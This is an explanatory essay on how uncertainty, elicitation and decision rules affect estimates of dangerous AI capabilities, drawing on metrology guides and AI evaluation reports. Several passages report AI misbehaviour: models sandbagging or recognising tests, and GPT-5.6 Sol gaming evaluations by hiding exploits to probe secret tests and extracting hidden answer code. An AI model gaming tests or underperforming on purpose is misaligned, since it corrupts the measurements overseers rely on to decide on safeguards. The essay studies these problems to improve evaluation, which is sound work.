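Capability elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance, and too little of it makes an estimate too low. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives an early example. On CyberSecEval 2, a security benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5 percent of one common type of memory bug. Project Naptime gave the same model a better scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The model then exploited 71 percent of the bugs on a single attempt and all of them with several attempts. If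 the 5 percent had come from 100 tests, the upper end of its exact 95% interval would have been 11 percent, far below either later result.

A small computing budget has a similar effect. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports tests of six models on five benchmarks in software, mathematics and medicine, with budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. The models could also submit revised answers and summarize their earlier work to keep going. Scores rose substantially on several benchmarks, including FrontierMath, a set of expert-level mathematics problems. In AISI's tests on the 32-step attack, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, roughly the difference between completing 10 steps and 16.

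Newer models usually gained more from large budgets, so testing with a fixed budget understates their capabilities more than those of older models. This bias doesn't cancel when testers compare two generations of models, and an allowance based on last year's models may be too small for this year's.

Generous test conditions can also overstate what a user would get from the model. In one version of the experiment, the model could submit up to 999 answers and was told after each one whether it was correct. A user with an unsolved problem would have no answer key to provide this feedback, so the experiment also included a version without it.

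### Models that recognize tests

A model that recognizes a test may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging, or behave better than it would in ordinary use. Barnett and Thiergart warn that a model could fail hacking tests on purpose, leading its developer to adopt inadequate security. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI as saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

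Models that recognize a test do not always behave differently. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which reasoning models' remarks about being tested had little effect on what they did. Kaplan also notes that an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation. The bias from test recognition is hard to measure because testers would need to know how the model behaves when it does not suspect a test.

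In Kaplan's experiment, a precise test missed a real change. He fine-tuned two small open models on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful, and measured whether they became more likely to seek resources or comply with harmful requests. His method could reliably detect shifts of a few percentage points. When one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, reasoned before answering, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three quarters of the advice it was trained on was harmful. With reasoning switched off, the same model's answers shifted steadily as the harmful share rose.

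Kaplan found no sign that his results came from models recognizing that they were being tested, though he could not rule it out. His experiment concerns models' tendencies rather than their capabilities. But capability tests are also run in particular settings, and asking more questions in one setting would not show what happens in another.

### Flawed tasks and the GPT-5.6 Sol result

Flaws in tasks can make an estimate too high or too low. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) considers a test in which a model must find a weakness in some code. If the weakness appeared in its training data, the model may remember the solution. If the model has internet access, it may look the solution up. Cutting off access prevents the lookup but makes the test less realistic, since real attackers can use the internet.

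A model can also exploit flaws in the test. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same standard software. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer.

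The estimate depends heavily on how METR scores these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The standard method gives an interval 35 hours wide. Counting the cheating attempts as successes raises the estimate by more than 258 hours, over seven times that width. The comparison is less extreme on a logarithmic scale, which suits time horizons better, but the estimate still rises by a factor of about 24, while the interval spans a factor of 8. Even discarding the attempts raises the estimate to 71 hours, well above the standard interval's upper end of 40.

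With a developer threshold of 100 hours, Sol would be clearly below it if cheating counted as failure. If the cheating attempts were discarded, Sol's interval would straddle the threshold, and if cheating counted as success, Sol's estimate would be far above it. An analyst who published only the standard result would not show readers that the comparison depends on how cheating is counted.

None of the three ways of treating the cheating attempts is clearly right. Counting them as failures assumes that Sol could not have solved the tasks honestly, and counting them as successes credits Sol with a skill it did not demonstrate. Discarding them left METR with no data for several informative long tasks. If METR could repeat the attempts with the loopholes closed, some would probably succeed and others fail, so Sol's time horizon without cheating probably lies between 11.3 hours and the highest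 estimate. Cheating that METR failed to detect could put it below 11.3 hours.

METR does not consider any of the figures a robust measurement, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which it trusts its tasks. It nevertheless judged, from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. It therefore believed that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. The scores and the trend are reasonable evidence but weaker than a sound direct measurement, because OpenAI supplied the scores and a trend can't show whether a particular model departs from it.

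METR's interval also leaves out error in the human task times. METR sets a task's length to the average time of the people who completed it and treats that average as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) found that including the uncertainty in these times widened the models' intervals by 14 percent. Accounting for failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the spread between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. For Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes, that gives a range of 139 to 736 minutes, about as wide as METR's published interval of 170 to 729 minutes.

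The estimated doubling time of the horizons changed by less than 10 percent in every version, because an error in the human times affects old and new models alike. AI wrote nearly all the code for this reanalysis, so its exact figures need checking. Whatever the exact figures, an error that hardly affects the trend can still put a model on the wrong side of a fixed threshold.

### Few tasks or a single environment

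An estimate can also look more precise than it is because it depends on very few tasks. METR (2026) used five tasks in its preliminary testing of Claude Opus 5.5. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, only 5 of the 228 tasks in METR's main suite take people 16 hours or longer, which makes estimates in that range unstable.

A hierarchical model separates variation between tasks from variation between runs of the same task. It gives each task its own success rate and treats these rates as draws from a wider population. If $\sigma_{task}$ is the standard deviation of the rates between tasks, $\sigma_{run}$ is the typical variation between runs of one task, and the tester runs each of $T$ tasks $R$ times, then

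$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{task}^2}{T} + \frac{\sigma_{run}^2}{TR}}.$$

More runs shrink only the second term. If the success rates have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.3, then $\sigma_{run}^2$ is 0.16.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tasks, 10 runs each | 50 | 0.146 |
| 5 tasks, 100 runs each | 500 | 0.135 |
| 50 tasks, 1 run each | 50 | 0.071 |

Spreading 50 runs over 50 tasks instead of five halves the standard error, while doing ten times as many runs on the original five tasks barely reduces it. An analyst who neither separates the variation between tasks from the variation between runs nor clusters the standard errors by task would report 0.071 instead of 0.146 for the 50 runs on five tasks. This kind of mistake seems common. Kaplan cites a finding by Messing that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60 percent too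 small, so the correct ones would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as large.

A hierarchical model can estimate the variation between tasks only roughly from five tasks, and not at all from a single cyber range. The formula assumes that the tasks are a random sample of the work that matters. Testers usually choose tasks they can build and score, so even a correct standard error leaves out the bias from that choice.

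### The distance from a test to real harm

AISI's newest cyber range illustrates several of these errors. Zero Energy is a simulated company network with stronger defenses than The Last Ones and no planted route for an attacker. In December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it.

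The exact 95% interval for 12 successes in 12 attempts is 0.74 to 1, which is above many possible thresholds. But it describes success only on this network under these conditions. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats, which would probably affect an estimate of success against a real company in different ways.

| Condition of the test | Probable effect on the estimate |
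|---|---|
| No human or AI team responded to the attack | Too high |
| Some Windows protections were off | Too high |
| A router error let the model reach protected services early | Too high |
| No human steered the model, and its budget was limited | Too low |
| The network was small, with no cloud services, real users or outdated systems | Unclear |
| The model's own safeguards were off | Too high for the public version |

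A report can print such a list beside the interval so readers don't mistake the interval for the total uncertainty. Combining the entries into a single number is harder, because nobody has measured most of the effects and some oppose each other. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but cautioned that it doesn't prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organization.

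In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the commentator Naam argues that benchmarks overstate performance in real work because their designers favor tasks that a computer can mark as passed or failed. He cites OpenAI's data on work inside the company, where the length of task that AI could complete 80 percent of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted.

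METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks in an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Models did worse on tasks that required judgment, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR's staff did not find any of the model-designed evaluations useful.

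These findings point in the opposite direction from weak elicitation, which makes scores too low. The two biases won't necessarily cancel out. Weak elicitation may be the larger problem in a test of finding software bugs, while overly tidy tasks may matter more in a test of running a research project.

### Allowing for errors that nobody has measured

A sensitivity range is the simplest way to handle disputed analysis choices. The analyst repeats the calculation under each defensible choice and reports the lowest and highest results. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimates run from 11.3 to over 270 hours, depending on how cheating is treated. Sol exceeds a 2-hour threshold even at the bottom of the standard interval, but whether it exceeds a 100-hour threshold depends on the treatment of cheating.

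Such a range has no stated probability of containing the truth, and it covers only the choices the analyst thought of. The analyst also has an incentive to leave out inconvenient choices, so the test plan should list the choices before anyone sees the results.

Testers can correct for weak elicitation by adding an allowance to the estimate. In the opening example, the correct allowance of 0.15 would move the interval to 0.42 to 0.48, above the threshold of 0.40. But testers rarely know the correct allowance. Suppose they judge it to be 0.10, with a standard error of 0.05. The corrected estimate is 0.40, and the combined standard error is $\sqrt{0.015^2 + 0.05^2}$, or 0.052. The interval runs from 0.30 to 0.50, and it would be almost as wide even with unlimited attempts.

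The testers would learn more by giving a second team better tools and larger budgets than by running the same test again. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* recommends reporting performance over a range of budgets, not just one. If performance is still rising at the largest budget, the final score is not the model's limit. A flat curve is more reassuring but not conclusive, because a time limit or poor handling of long contexts can also flatten it. Some developers include a safety buffer for later improvements in their frameworks.

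Kaplan recommends checking the test itself. Testers first compare two samples from the same model, which should show no difference. They then measure models altered by known amounts and state how large a change the test could have missed. If an AI judge has the same biases before and after a change, these mostly cancel in the comparison. But the method can't detect a change that falls entirely within the judge's blind spots.

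### Whether tests can establish an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart argue that testers cannot establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities by observing its behavior. A model that completes a task has shown at least that much ability, but when it fails, either it lacks the ability or the testers did not bring it out, and they have no principled way to tell which. Further training, a better scaffold or a new way of interacting with the model might turn the failure into a success. AISI similarly describes its Zero Energy results as minimum capabilities, not upper limits.

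The one-sided upper bounds that statisticians calculate from zero successes apply to the success rate under one test setup. Barnett and Thiergart are concerned with every setup that someone might later try, so their argument does not contradict those bounds. Even lower bounds need some care, since Sol's cheating attempts did not demonstrate the skills that METR meant to test.

The best reply is that a decision about misuse requires a bound only on what attackers can get the model to do, not on everything it could ever do. Testers can have advantages over attackers, such as a version of the model without safety training and the ability to fine-tune it for the dangerous task. If testers with these advantages fail, less capable attackers probably will too. Barnett and Thiergart accept this in principle but think current evaluations fall short.

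The reply also depends on the model's weights staying secure. If the developer publishes them or someone steals them, attackers can fine-tune the model too. A state with large resources might outperform the testers anyway. The reply also doesn't apply to a misaligned model acting on its own, which might use abilities that no human managed to elicit.

For misuse, the argument is a much stronger objection to claiming certainty than to estimating a probability. As in Kaur's example of skilled testers, a failed search lowers the odds that the model has a dangerous capability, dividing them by $1/(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability that the testers would find the capability if the model had it. Testers could estimate $q$ by training models to hide a known skill and giving them to a team that doesn't know what to look for. If the team found the skill in 18 of 20 models, the exact 95% interval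 for $q$ would be 0.68 to 0.99, and a failed search would divide the odds by between 3 and 80.

Even that calculation assumes that real dangerous capabilities are as easy to find as the planted ones. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that this holds for abilities beyond human level. Testers can train a model to reveal a skill when they have examples of it, but they have no examples of an attack that no human has invented.

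## Decision rules for estimates near the line

People who agree on an estimate, its interval and its likely biases can still disagree about what to do when the interval contains the line. A decision rule settles this in advance by specifying which decision follows from each result. UKAS's *Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2024), a guide from the body that accredits laboratories in the United Kingdom, calls a decision "worthless" if nobody considered the uncertainty at any stage.

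### Five rules applied to 3 successes in 10

The first checkpoint of Claude Mythos Preview that AISI tested completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. Suppose again that the line is a true completion rate of one half. Acting on the result means treating the model as above the line and applying the safeguards, while clearing the model means treating it as below the line. The bounds in the table are exact one-sided 95% bounds, and the probability assumes a flat prior.

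| Rule | Result for 3 of 10 | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Take the estimate at face value | Estimate 0.30 | Clear |
| Act only if the lower bound exceeds the line | Lower bound 0.09 | Clear |
| Act if the upper bound exceeds the line | Upper bound 0.61 | Act |
| Act if the probability of being above the line exceeds 5% | Probability 11% | Act |
| Choose the smaller expected loss, if a false clearance costs 19 times as much as a false alarm | Clearing 2.15, acting 0.89 | Act |

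For the last row, suppose a false alarm causes a loss of 1 unit and a false clearance causes a loss of 19. Clearing the model is a mistake with probability 0.113, so its expected loss is 0.113 × 19, or 2.15. Acting is a mistake with probability 0.887, so its expected loss is 0.89.

The last two rules depend on numbers that someone has to choose. A cutoff of 20 percent would clear the model, and so would treating a false clearance as only 4 times as bad. Both rules also depend on the prior. If the prior counts eight failures by similar earlier models, the probability falls to 0.2 percent and both rules clear the model. The bounds use only the ten attempts, so they are harder to manipulate but ignore relevant knowledge.

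### An even chance of error at the line

Metrologists, who study measurement, call the face-value rule simple acceptance. The rule is weakest near the line. If a model's true rate is exactly at the line, about half of all estimates fall on each side, so the model is about as likely to pass as to fail. *Finite-Sample Decision Instability in Threshold-Based Process Capability Approval* (2026) proves this for factory tests with large samples. More testing narrows the region in which the risk of a wrong decision is close to one half, but it doesn't help a model exactly at the line, because the estimates still scatter evenly around it.

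Either decision also has a 50 percent chance of being wrong when the estimate, rather than the true value, is at the line. This assumes a symmetric distribution and no strong prior, so that half of the probability lies on each side.

Simple acceptance is also known as "shared risk", because the producer and the buyer of a product agree to share the consequences of mistakes. OIML's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), an edition of the international guide JCGM 106 for the measurements used in law and trade, explains that the buyer often bears the cost of a false acceptance and the producer that of a false rejection. For AI models, the public would bear much of the harm from a false clearance and the developer most of the harm from a false alarm, so making the two errors equally likely would not divide the harm equally.

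Laboratories can make simple acceptance safer by setting a minimum precision. In one example from UKAS, a vehicle passes if its measured weight is below 2,200 kg and the uncertainty is at most 100 kg. Otherwise it fails, so no vehicle can pass on a very imprecise scale. A measurement at the limit still has a one-half chance of error, but fewer vehicles are close enough to the limit for this to matter.

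### Guard bands

A guard band reduces one kind of error by moving the point at which the decision changes. In the terms of JCGM 106, the tolerance limit $T$ is the limit on the true value, and the acceptance limit $A$ is the highest measured value that still passes. The guard band is the gap between them:

$$w = T - A = k\,u,$$

where $u$ is the standard uncertainty of the measurement (for a test result with only sampling error, the standard error) and $k$ is a number chosen in advance. The guide itself writes $w = rU$ with $U = 2u$, so its multiplier $r$ is half of $k$. A common choice is $r = 1$, or $k = 2$, which limits the probability of a false acceptance to 2.3 percent for a normal distribution.

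For a dangerous capability, acceptance means clearing the model. Suppose the line is a success rate of 0.40 and testers run 150 attempts, which gives a standard error of 0.04 near the line. With $k = 1.645$, the guard band is 0.066 and the acceptance limit is 0.334. An estimate of 0.36 would pass under simple acceptance but not with the guard band.

JCGM 106 calls this guarded acceptance. The opposite is guarded rejection, which sets the acceptance limit above the tolerance limit, at 0.466 in this example. The table gives the chance of a wrong decision under each rule, treating the standard error as 0.04 throughout.

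| True rate | Possible error | Simple acceptance (limit 0.40) | Guarded acceptance (limit 0.334) | Guarded rejection (limit 0.466) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | False clearance | 2% | 0.01% | 36% |
| 0.44 | False clearance | 16% | 0.4% | 74% |
| Just above 0.40 | False clearance | 50% | 5% | 95% |
| Just below 0.40 | False alarm | 50% | 95% | 5% |
| 0.36 | False alarm | 16% | 74% | 0.4% |
| 0.32 | False alarm | 2% | 36% | 0.01% |

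A guard band doesn't reduce total error near the line. Guarded acceptance cuts false clearances at 0.44 from 16 to 0.4 percent but raises false alarms at 0.36 from 16 to 74 percent. Reducing both error rates requires a smaller standard error.

Guarded rejection suits decisions where a false accusation would be worse than a missed violation. In OIML's example, the speed limit is 100 km/h and the radar has a relative uncertainty of 2 percent. Police who want to be 99.9 percent sure that a driver was speeding should issue tickets only at 107 km/h or above.

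The share of rejected items that were good depends on how many items are close to the limit. In another of OIML's examples, 10 of every 100 resistors a machine makes are outside the tolerance. Inspection with a small guard band passes 84 of the 100, only one of which is bad. It rejects the other 16, but 7 of those are good.

A third example in the guide misstates the risk of rejecting good items. A maker of ball bearings chooses a guard band of 1.3 standard uncertainties so that only 0.1 percent of all bearings are bad ones that pass inspection. The guide gives the risk of rejecting good bearings as about 75 of every 1,000 that fail inspection, but by its own definition, it should be 75 of every 1,000 made. Since 4.2 percent of all bearings are bad, about 116 in 1,000 fail, and nearly two-thirds of those are good.

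AI developers can't calculate such shares reliably, because they release few models and nobody knows how the true capabilities are distributed. But a developer whose models keep improving will eventually have one near a threshold, whereas a factory may keep its products well away from its limit for years.

Guard bands are beginning to appear in AI evaluation. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) applies one to a system meant for underground navigation and rescue. One criterion limits how often the system predicts classes that are no longer present. A system guessing at random would do so 55.8 percent of the time, and the limit is half that, 27.9 percent. This guard band is a fixed fraction of the random-guessing rate rather than a multiple of the standard error, so its width doesn't depend on how precise the test is.

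### Setting the guard band from costs

The multiplier $k$ can come from the costs of the two errors. Let $q$ be the probability, given the data, that the model is above the line. If the developer clears the model, the expected loss is $q\,C_{FC}$, where $C_{FC}$ is the cost of a false clearance. If the developer acts, it is $(1-q)\,C_{FA}$, where $C_{FA}$ is the cost of a false alarm. Acting is better when

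$$q\,C_{FC} > (1-q)\,C_{FA}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad q > \frac{C_{FA}}{C_{FA} + C_{FC}}.$$

Only the relative harm of the two errors matters. If a false clearance is $\lambda$ times as harmful as a false alarm, the developer should act when $q$ exceeds $1/(1+\lambda)$, which is 5 percent when $\lambda = 19$.

For a normal distribution, $q$ is 5 percent when the estimate is 1.645 standard errors below the line, so this cost ratio gives the guard band in the example above. *Risk-Calibrated Process Capability Approval with Finite Samples* (Jiang and Yang, 2026) derives the same formula for factories, where a product must exceed a minimum, so the guard band lies above the limit. The table also gives the acceptance limits for a line of 0.40 and a standard error of 0.04.

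| Cost of a false clearance relative to a false alarm | Act if the probability exceeds | $k$ | Acceptance limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/19 | 95% | −1.645 | 0.466 |
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 20% | 0.842 | 0.366 |
| 9 | 10% | 1.282 | 0.349 |
| 19 | 5% | 1.645 | 0.334 |
| 99 | 1% | 2.326 | 0.307 |

With a normal distribution and a flat prior, the rules in the first table of this section are all versions of this one. Taking the estimate at face value implies that a false clearance and a false alarm are equally bad. Acting when the 95% upper bound exceeds the line implies that a false clearance is 19 times as bad as a false alarm. Acting only when the 95% lower bound exceeds the line implies the reverse ratio, which few people would openly defend for a catastrophic capability. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) similarly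 describes guard-band rules as implicit approximations of cost-based ones.

Jiang and Yang tested the cost-based rule in simulations with 32 measurements per product. For a product exactly at the limit and a cost ratio of 20, the average loss fell from 8.05 under simple acceptance to 0.53 with the guard band. This reduction depends on counting the product as failing, as they do in this calculation, although their definitions count it as passing. If it counted as passing, every rejection would be a mistake, and the average loss would be about 0.60 under simple acceptance and 0.97 with the guard band. The simulation shows that a guard band saves money only for products at or just below the limit, and Jiang and Yang acknowledge that it can cost more for products just above it.

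### Disputed costs

Nobody can measure precisely how much harm a false clearance would cause. Anterola and colleagues, who base their misuse thresholds on expected harm, say in their conclusion that important quantitative uncertainties remain even for cyber risk, the domain with the best data. A critic could reasonably doubt a rule that requires an estimate of that harm.

One reply is that every decision rule involves a judgment about how bad a missed threshold crossing is relative to a false alarm. A developer who refuses to state this cost ratio and takes the estimate at face value still acts as though the ratio were 1. Stating it lets others object to it.

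Even a large disagreement about the ratio also changes the decision for only a narrow range of estimates. If one side thinks a false clearance is 5 times as bad as the opposite error and the other thinks it is 50 times as bad, their guard bands are 0.97 and 2.06 standard errors. With 150 attempts, their acceptance limits are 0.361 and 0.318, so they disagree only about estimates between those values. With 600 attempts, the limits would be 0.381 and 0.359, and that range would be half as wide.

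It often helps to calculate how many times worse than a false alarm a false clearance must be to change the decision. For 3 successes in 10 attempts and a line of one half, the ratio is 7.8. The two sides then have to agree only on whether a false clearance is more or less than about 8 times as bad, which is easier than agreeing on an exact figure. For an estimate of 0.30 from 150 attempts and a line of 0.40, the ratio is about 160, so people who disagree widely about how bad each error is could still agree to clear the model.

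The developer shouldn't choose the ratio alone. Phillips and Krystek (2014), in *Assessment of Conformity, Decision Rules and Risk Analysis*, call evaluating uncertainty a technical activity and selecting a decision rule a business decision. That works for a manufacturer that pays for its own recalls, but when a false clearance would harm people outside the company, the ratio is a question of public policy. Jiang and Yang suggest ratios of 20 or more for safety-critical parts in cars, aircraft and medical devices, and 5 to 10 for ordinary consumer products, but these are rough guides rather than measurements.

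### Extreme costs

Catastrophes raise a harder objection. If a false clearance is a million times as bad as a false alarm, the developer should act whenever the model has more than a one-in-a-million chance of being above the line, and it seems that no model could ever pass.

Sampling error alone doesn't lead to this result. A ratio of a million gives a guard band of 4.75 standard errors, so in the 150-attempt example the model would still be cleared with an estimate below 0.21, if the normal approximation could be trusted so far into the tail. In a similar example from Kaur, a regulator regards an unsafe release as 100 times as bad as a delay and initially thinks a model is equally likely to produce harmful output 1 percent or 0.5 percent of the time. The regulator needs 915 harmless answers in a row to approve the model. By the same formula, a ratio of 1,000 requires 1,372, so each tenfold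 increase in the ratio adds only about 457 prompts.

For a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, however, Kaur's regulator needs 92,097 prompts for the ratio of 100, far more than evaluators currently use.

Errors that the interval doesn't cover create a stricter limit. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that the model is above the line but the testers failed to bring out its ability. However many attempts they add, $q$, the probability that the model is above the line, can't fall below 1 percent. The developer must then act whenever failing to act on a model above the line would be more than 99 times as bad as acting on one below it. The objection is therefore correct when that ratio is extreme enough, even for a very large test.

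If safeguards impose little burden and the possible harm is extreme, a developer may be right to apply them to every model that could plausibly have the capability, as people wear seat belts on every trip. The decision is then the same whatever the test result, so the test is useful only for other purposes, such as choosing how strong the safeguards should be.

If the safeguards are expensive, the developer needs to examine the losses assigned to each error more closely. The formula assigns the same loss to every false clearance, but a model barely above the line would usually do much less damage than one far above it. The relevant loss is the extra expected harm from leaving this model without safeguards, not the harm from the worst imaginable catastrophe. The loss from a false alarm should include the model's forgone benefits and the decline in trust if most warnings turn out to be wrong.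 These corrections often make the ratio smaller. If it remains extreme, the developer needs evidence that reduces the 1 percent, such as a search by a second, better-equipped team.

### What each rule rewards

Developers usually decide how much to test, so a decision rule gives them reasons to test more or less. The table compares two rules for a line of 0.40, using exact one-sided tests at the 5 percent level. The middle column covers a dangerous model, which the developer clears unless the lower bound exceeds the line. The right-hand column covers a safe model, which the developer clears only if the upper bound is below the line.

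| Attempts | Chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 0.50 unless shown to be above | Chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 0.30 only if shown to be below |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 15% |
| 50 | 66% | 33% |
| 150 | 23% | 79% |
| 600 | below 0.1% | above 99% |

A developer with a dangerous model does best to stop after ten attempts if the rule clears straddling results, because more testing can only lower the model's chance of being cleared. If the rule flags those results instead, a developer with a safe model has a strong reason to run several hundred attempts. Under the face-value rule, weak testing still helps the developer with the dangerous model, but less than under the rule that clears straddling results. The model would be cleared 38 percent of the time with ten attempts and 10 percent of the time with fifty.

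*GUM-LPU uncertainty evaluation* (Greenwood, Bosnjakovic and colleagues, 2021) finds the same incentive in the market for calibration weights. The international rules for classifying these weights use a guard band, and suppliers want a low uncertainty because it narrows the band and so fewer good weights are rejected. Buyers may not share this interest, because a narrower band also lets suppliers sell weights that are further from their nominal mass, which increases the total uncertainty for a buyer who uses the nominal value. Similarly, raising the number of attempts from 150 to 600 moves the acceptance limit for an AI model from 0.334 to 0.367. The public gets fewer mistaken decisions, but the models that pass may be closer to the threshold.

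A guard band based on the standard error gives evaluators a reason to make their estimates more precise but not to improve elicitation, because poor prompting lowers the estimate without widening the band. JCGM 106 assumes that the measurer has already corrected for all recognized significant systematic effects. A rule for AI models would have to make that correction a condition, for example by requiring a minimum standard of elicitation before any result can count as a clearance.

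### When another measurement is worth its cost

A developer whose uncertainty interval straddles the threshold can also postpone the decision and test again. The value of information is how much the new data would reduce the expected loss, before subtracting the cost of collecting them. It depends on how likely the data are to change the decision.

For the model with 3 successes in 10, a line of one half and a cost ratio of 19, acting now has an expected loss of 0.887, where a false alarm counts as a loss of 1. Knowing the true rate would remove this loss, so no test of the rate could be worth more than 0.887.

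One more attempt would not help the developer decide, because it would act on either result. Even if the model failed, the probability of being above the line would fall only from 11.3 to 7.3 percent. Two failures in a row would reduce it to 4.6 percent, just low enough to clear the model.

With ten more attempts, the developer would clear the model if it succeeded in at most 3 of them. Given the first ten results and a flat prior, the probability that the model would be cleared is 56 percent. The expected loss falls as follows.

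| Source of loss after ten more attempts | Expected loss |
|---|---|
| Clearing a model that is above the line | 0.201 |
| Acting on a model that is below the line | 0.335 |
| Total | 0.536 |

The ten attempts are therefore worth 0.887 − 0.536, or about 0.35 times the cost of a false alarm. At AISI's price of about $85 a run, they would cost about $850, so they would be worth running if a false alarm cost more than about $2,400. Even a short delay to a major release would cost more than that.

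The result depends on the cost ratio. At a ratio of 2,000, the probability of being above the line would still be too high after ten straight failures, so the ten attempts would again be worth nothing and the developer would need a larger test. The calculation covers only sampling error, so the extra runs are worth less if the main doubt is about elicitation.

### Two-stage tests

Standards bodies have formal procedures for retesting. ISO's *Statistical methods* (2022), the guideline ISO 10576 on checking products against specified limits, recommends a two-stage procedure and offers a one-stage procedure as the alternative. According to the earlier edition (ISO, 2003), the aim is that later, more precise measurements should not overturn a declaration of conformity. This creates a large risk that items that only just conform will not be declared conforming, but a second stage reduces that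 risk.

In a hypothetical AI test that shows the effect, testers run 150 attempts and clear the model if the exact upper confidence bound on its success rate is below 0.40. If it isn't, they run another 150, pool all 300 results and apply the same test.

| True rate | Chance of clearing with one stage of 150 | Chance of clearing with two stages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 79% | 98% |
| 0.40 | 4% | 7% |

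Only about a fifth of safe models need the second stage, and it passes most of those that missed the limit by chance. But a model at the line also gets a second chance to pass. ISO describes this disadvantage as a slightly higher probability of declaring conformity for items just outside the limit, and offers the one-stage procedure to anyone who can't accept it. Testers could also make each stage stricter by using a significance level of about 3 percent at both, which would keep the overall level close to 5 percent.

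ISO's guideline gives no rules for a result that is still inconclusive. Holst, Thyregod and Wilrich also found no generally accepted rules for handling measurement uncertainty in conformity testing (*On Conformity Testing and the Use of Two Stage Procedures*).

### Testing until the model passes

Two planned stages are very different from unlimited retests. Suppose a model's true success rate is exactly 0.40, the developer runs batches of ten attempts, and a batch passes if its upper bound is below 0.40. Passing requires at most one success, which has a probability of 4.6 percent. The developer discards any batch that doesn't pass and runs another.

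| Batches the developer is willing to run | Chance that at least one passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6% |
| 5 | 21% |
| 10 | 38% |
| 20 | 61% |

Even a model with a true rate of 0.50 would have a 19 percent chance of passing at least one of twenty batches. A developer acting in good faith could end up rerunning the test until a batch passes, by looking for a technical fault after every bad result and never after a good one. An auditor who sees only the last batch can't tell that anything went wrong.

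Publishing and pooling every batch prevents the worst of this, but the chance of a false clearance still rises with each batch if the developer recalculates the usual 95% bound on the pooled data every time and stops as soon as the model passes. With no limit on the number of batches, a model exactly at the threshold would eventually pass.

Sequential tests allow repeated looks without this inflation. Many recent ones use e-values, which *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) explains as a gambler's winnings from betting against the null hypothesis. The bets are fair if the null hypothesis is true, so large winnings are evidence against it.

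To test whether a model's success rate is at least 0.40, a tester could start with 1 dollar and bet that the true rate is 0.25. Each failed attempt multiplies the money by 0.75/0.60, or 1.25, and each success multiplies it by 0.25/0.40, or 0.625. If the true rate is 0.40, the average multiplier is 0.6 × 1.25 + 0.4 × 0.625 = 1, so the tester breaks even on average. If the rate is higher, the tester loses on average. In either case, the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 1 in 20, however often the tester checks. The tester can therefore clear the model on reaching 20 dollars, with at most a 5 percent risk of false clearance.

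This freedom sometimes requires more evidence. A model that fails every attempt would pass the betting test after 14 attempts, while a fixed-size test needs only 6. If the true rate is 0.25, the betting test takes around 60 attempts on average, about as many as a fixed-size test needs for an 80 percent chance of clearing the model.

*CELEUS* (2026) uses this approach to evaluate language models with fewer labeled answers, and limits the chance of falsely rejecting the null hypothesis at any round. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) extends it to audits where the auditor chooses later tests after seeing earlier results. Both protect against misleading results caused by the choice of when to stop testing, but they don't help if the developer can change the prompts or the model between batches and start a new count. The plan therefore still has to define what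 counts as the same test.

### Responses between clearing and acting

A decision rule can have more than two outcomes. In an example from UKAS, a product must have a pressure of at most 120 kPa. It passes if the measured pressure is at or below 120 kPa and fails above 130 kPa, provided that the uncertainty is at most 2 kPa. In all other cases the laboratory tests it again.

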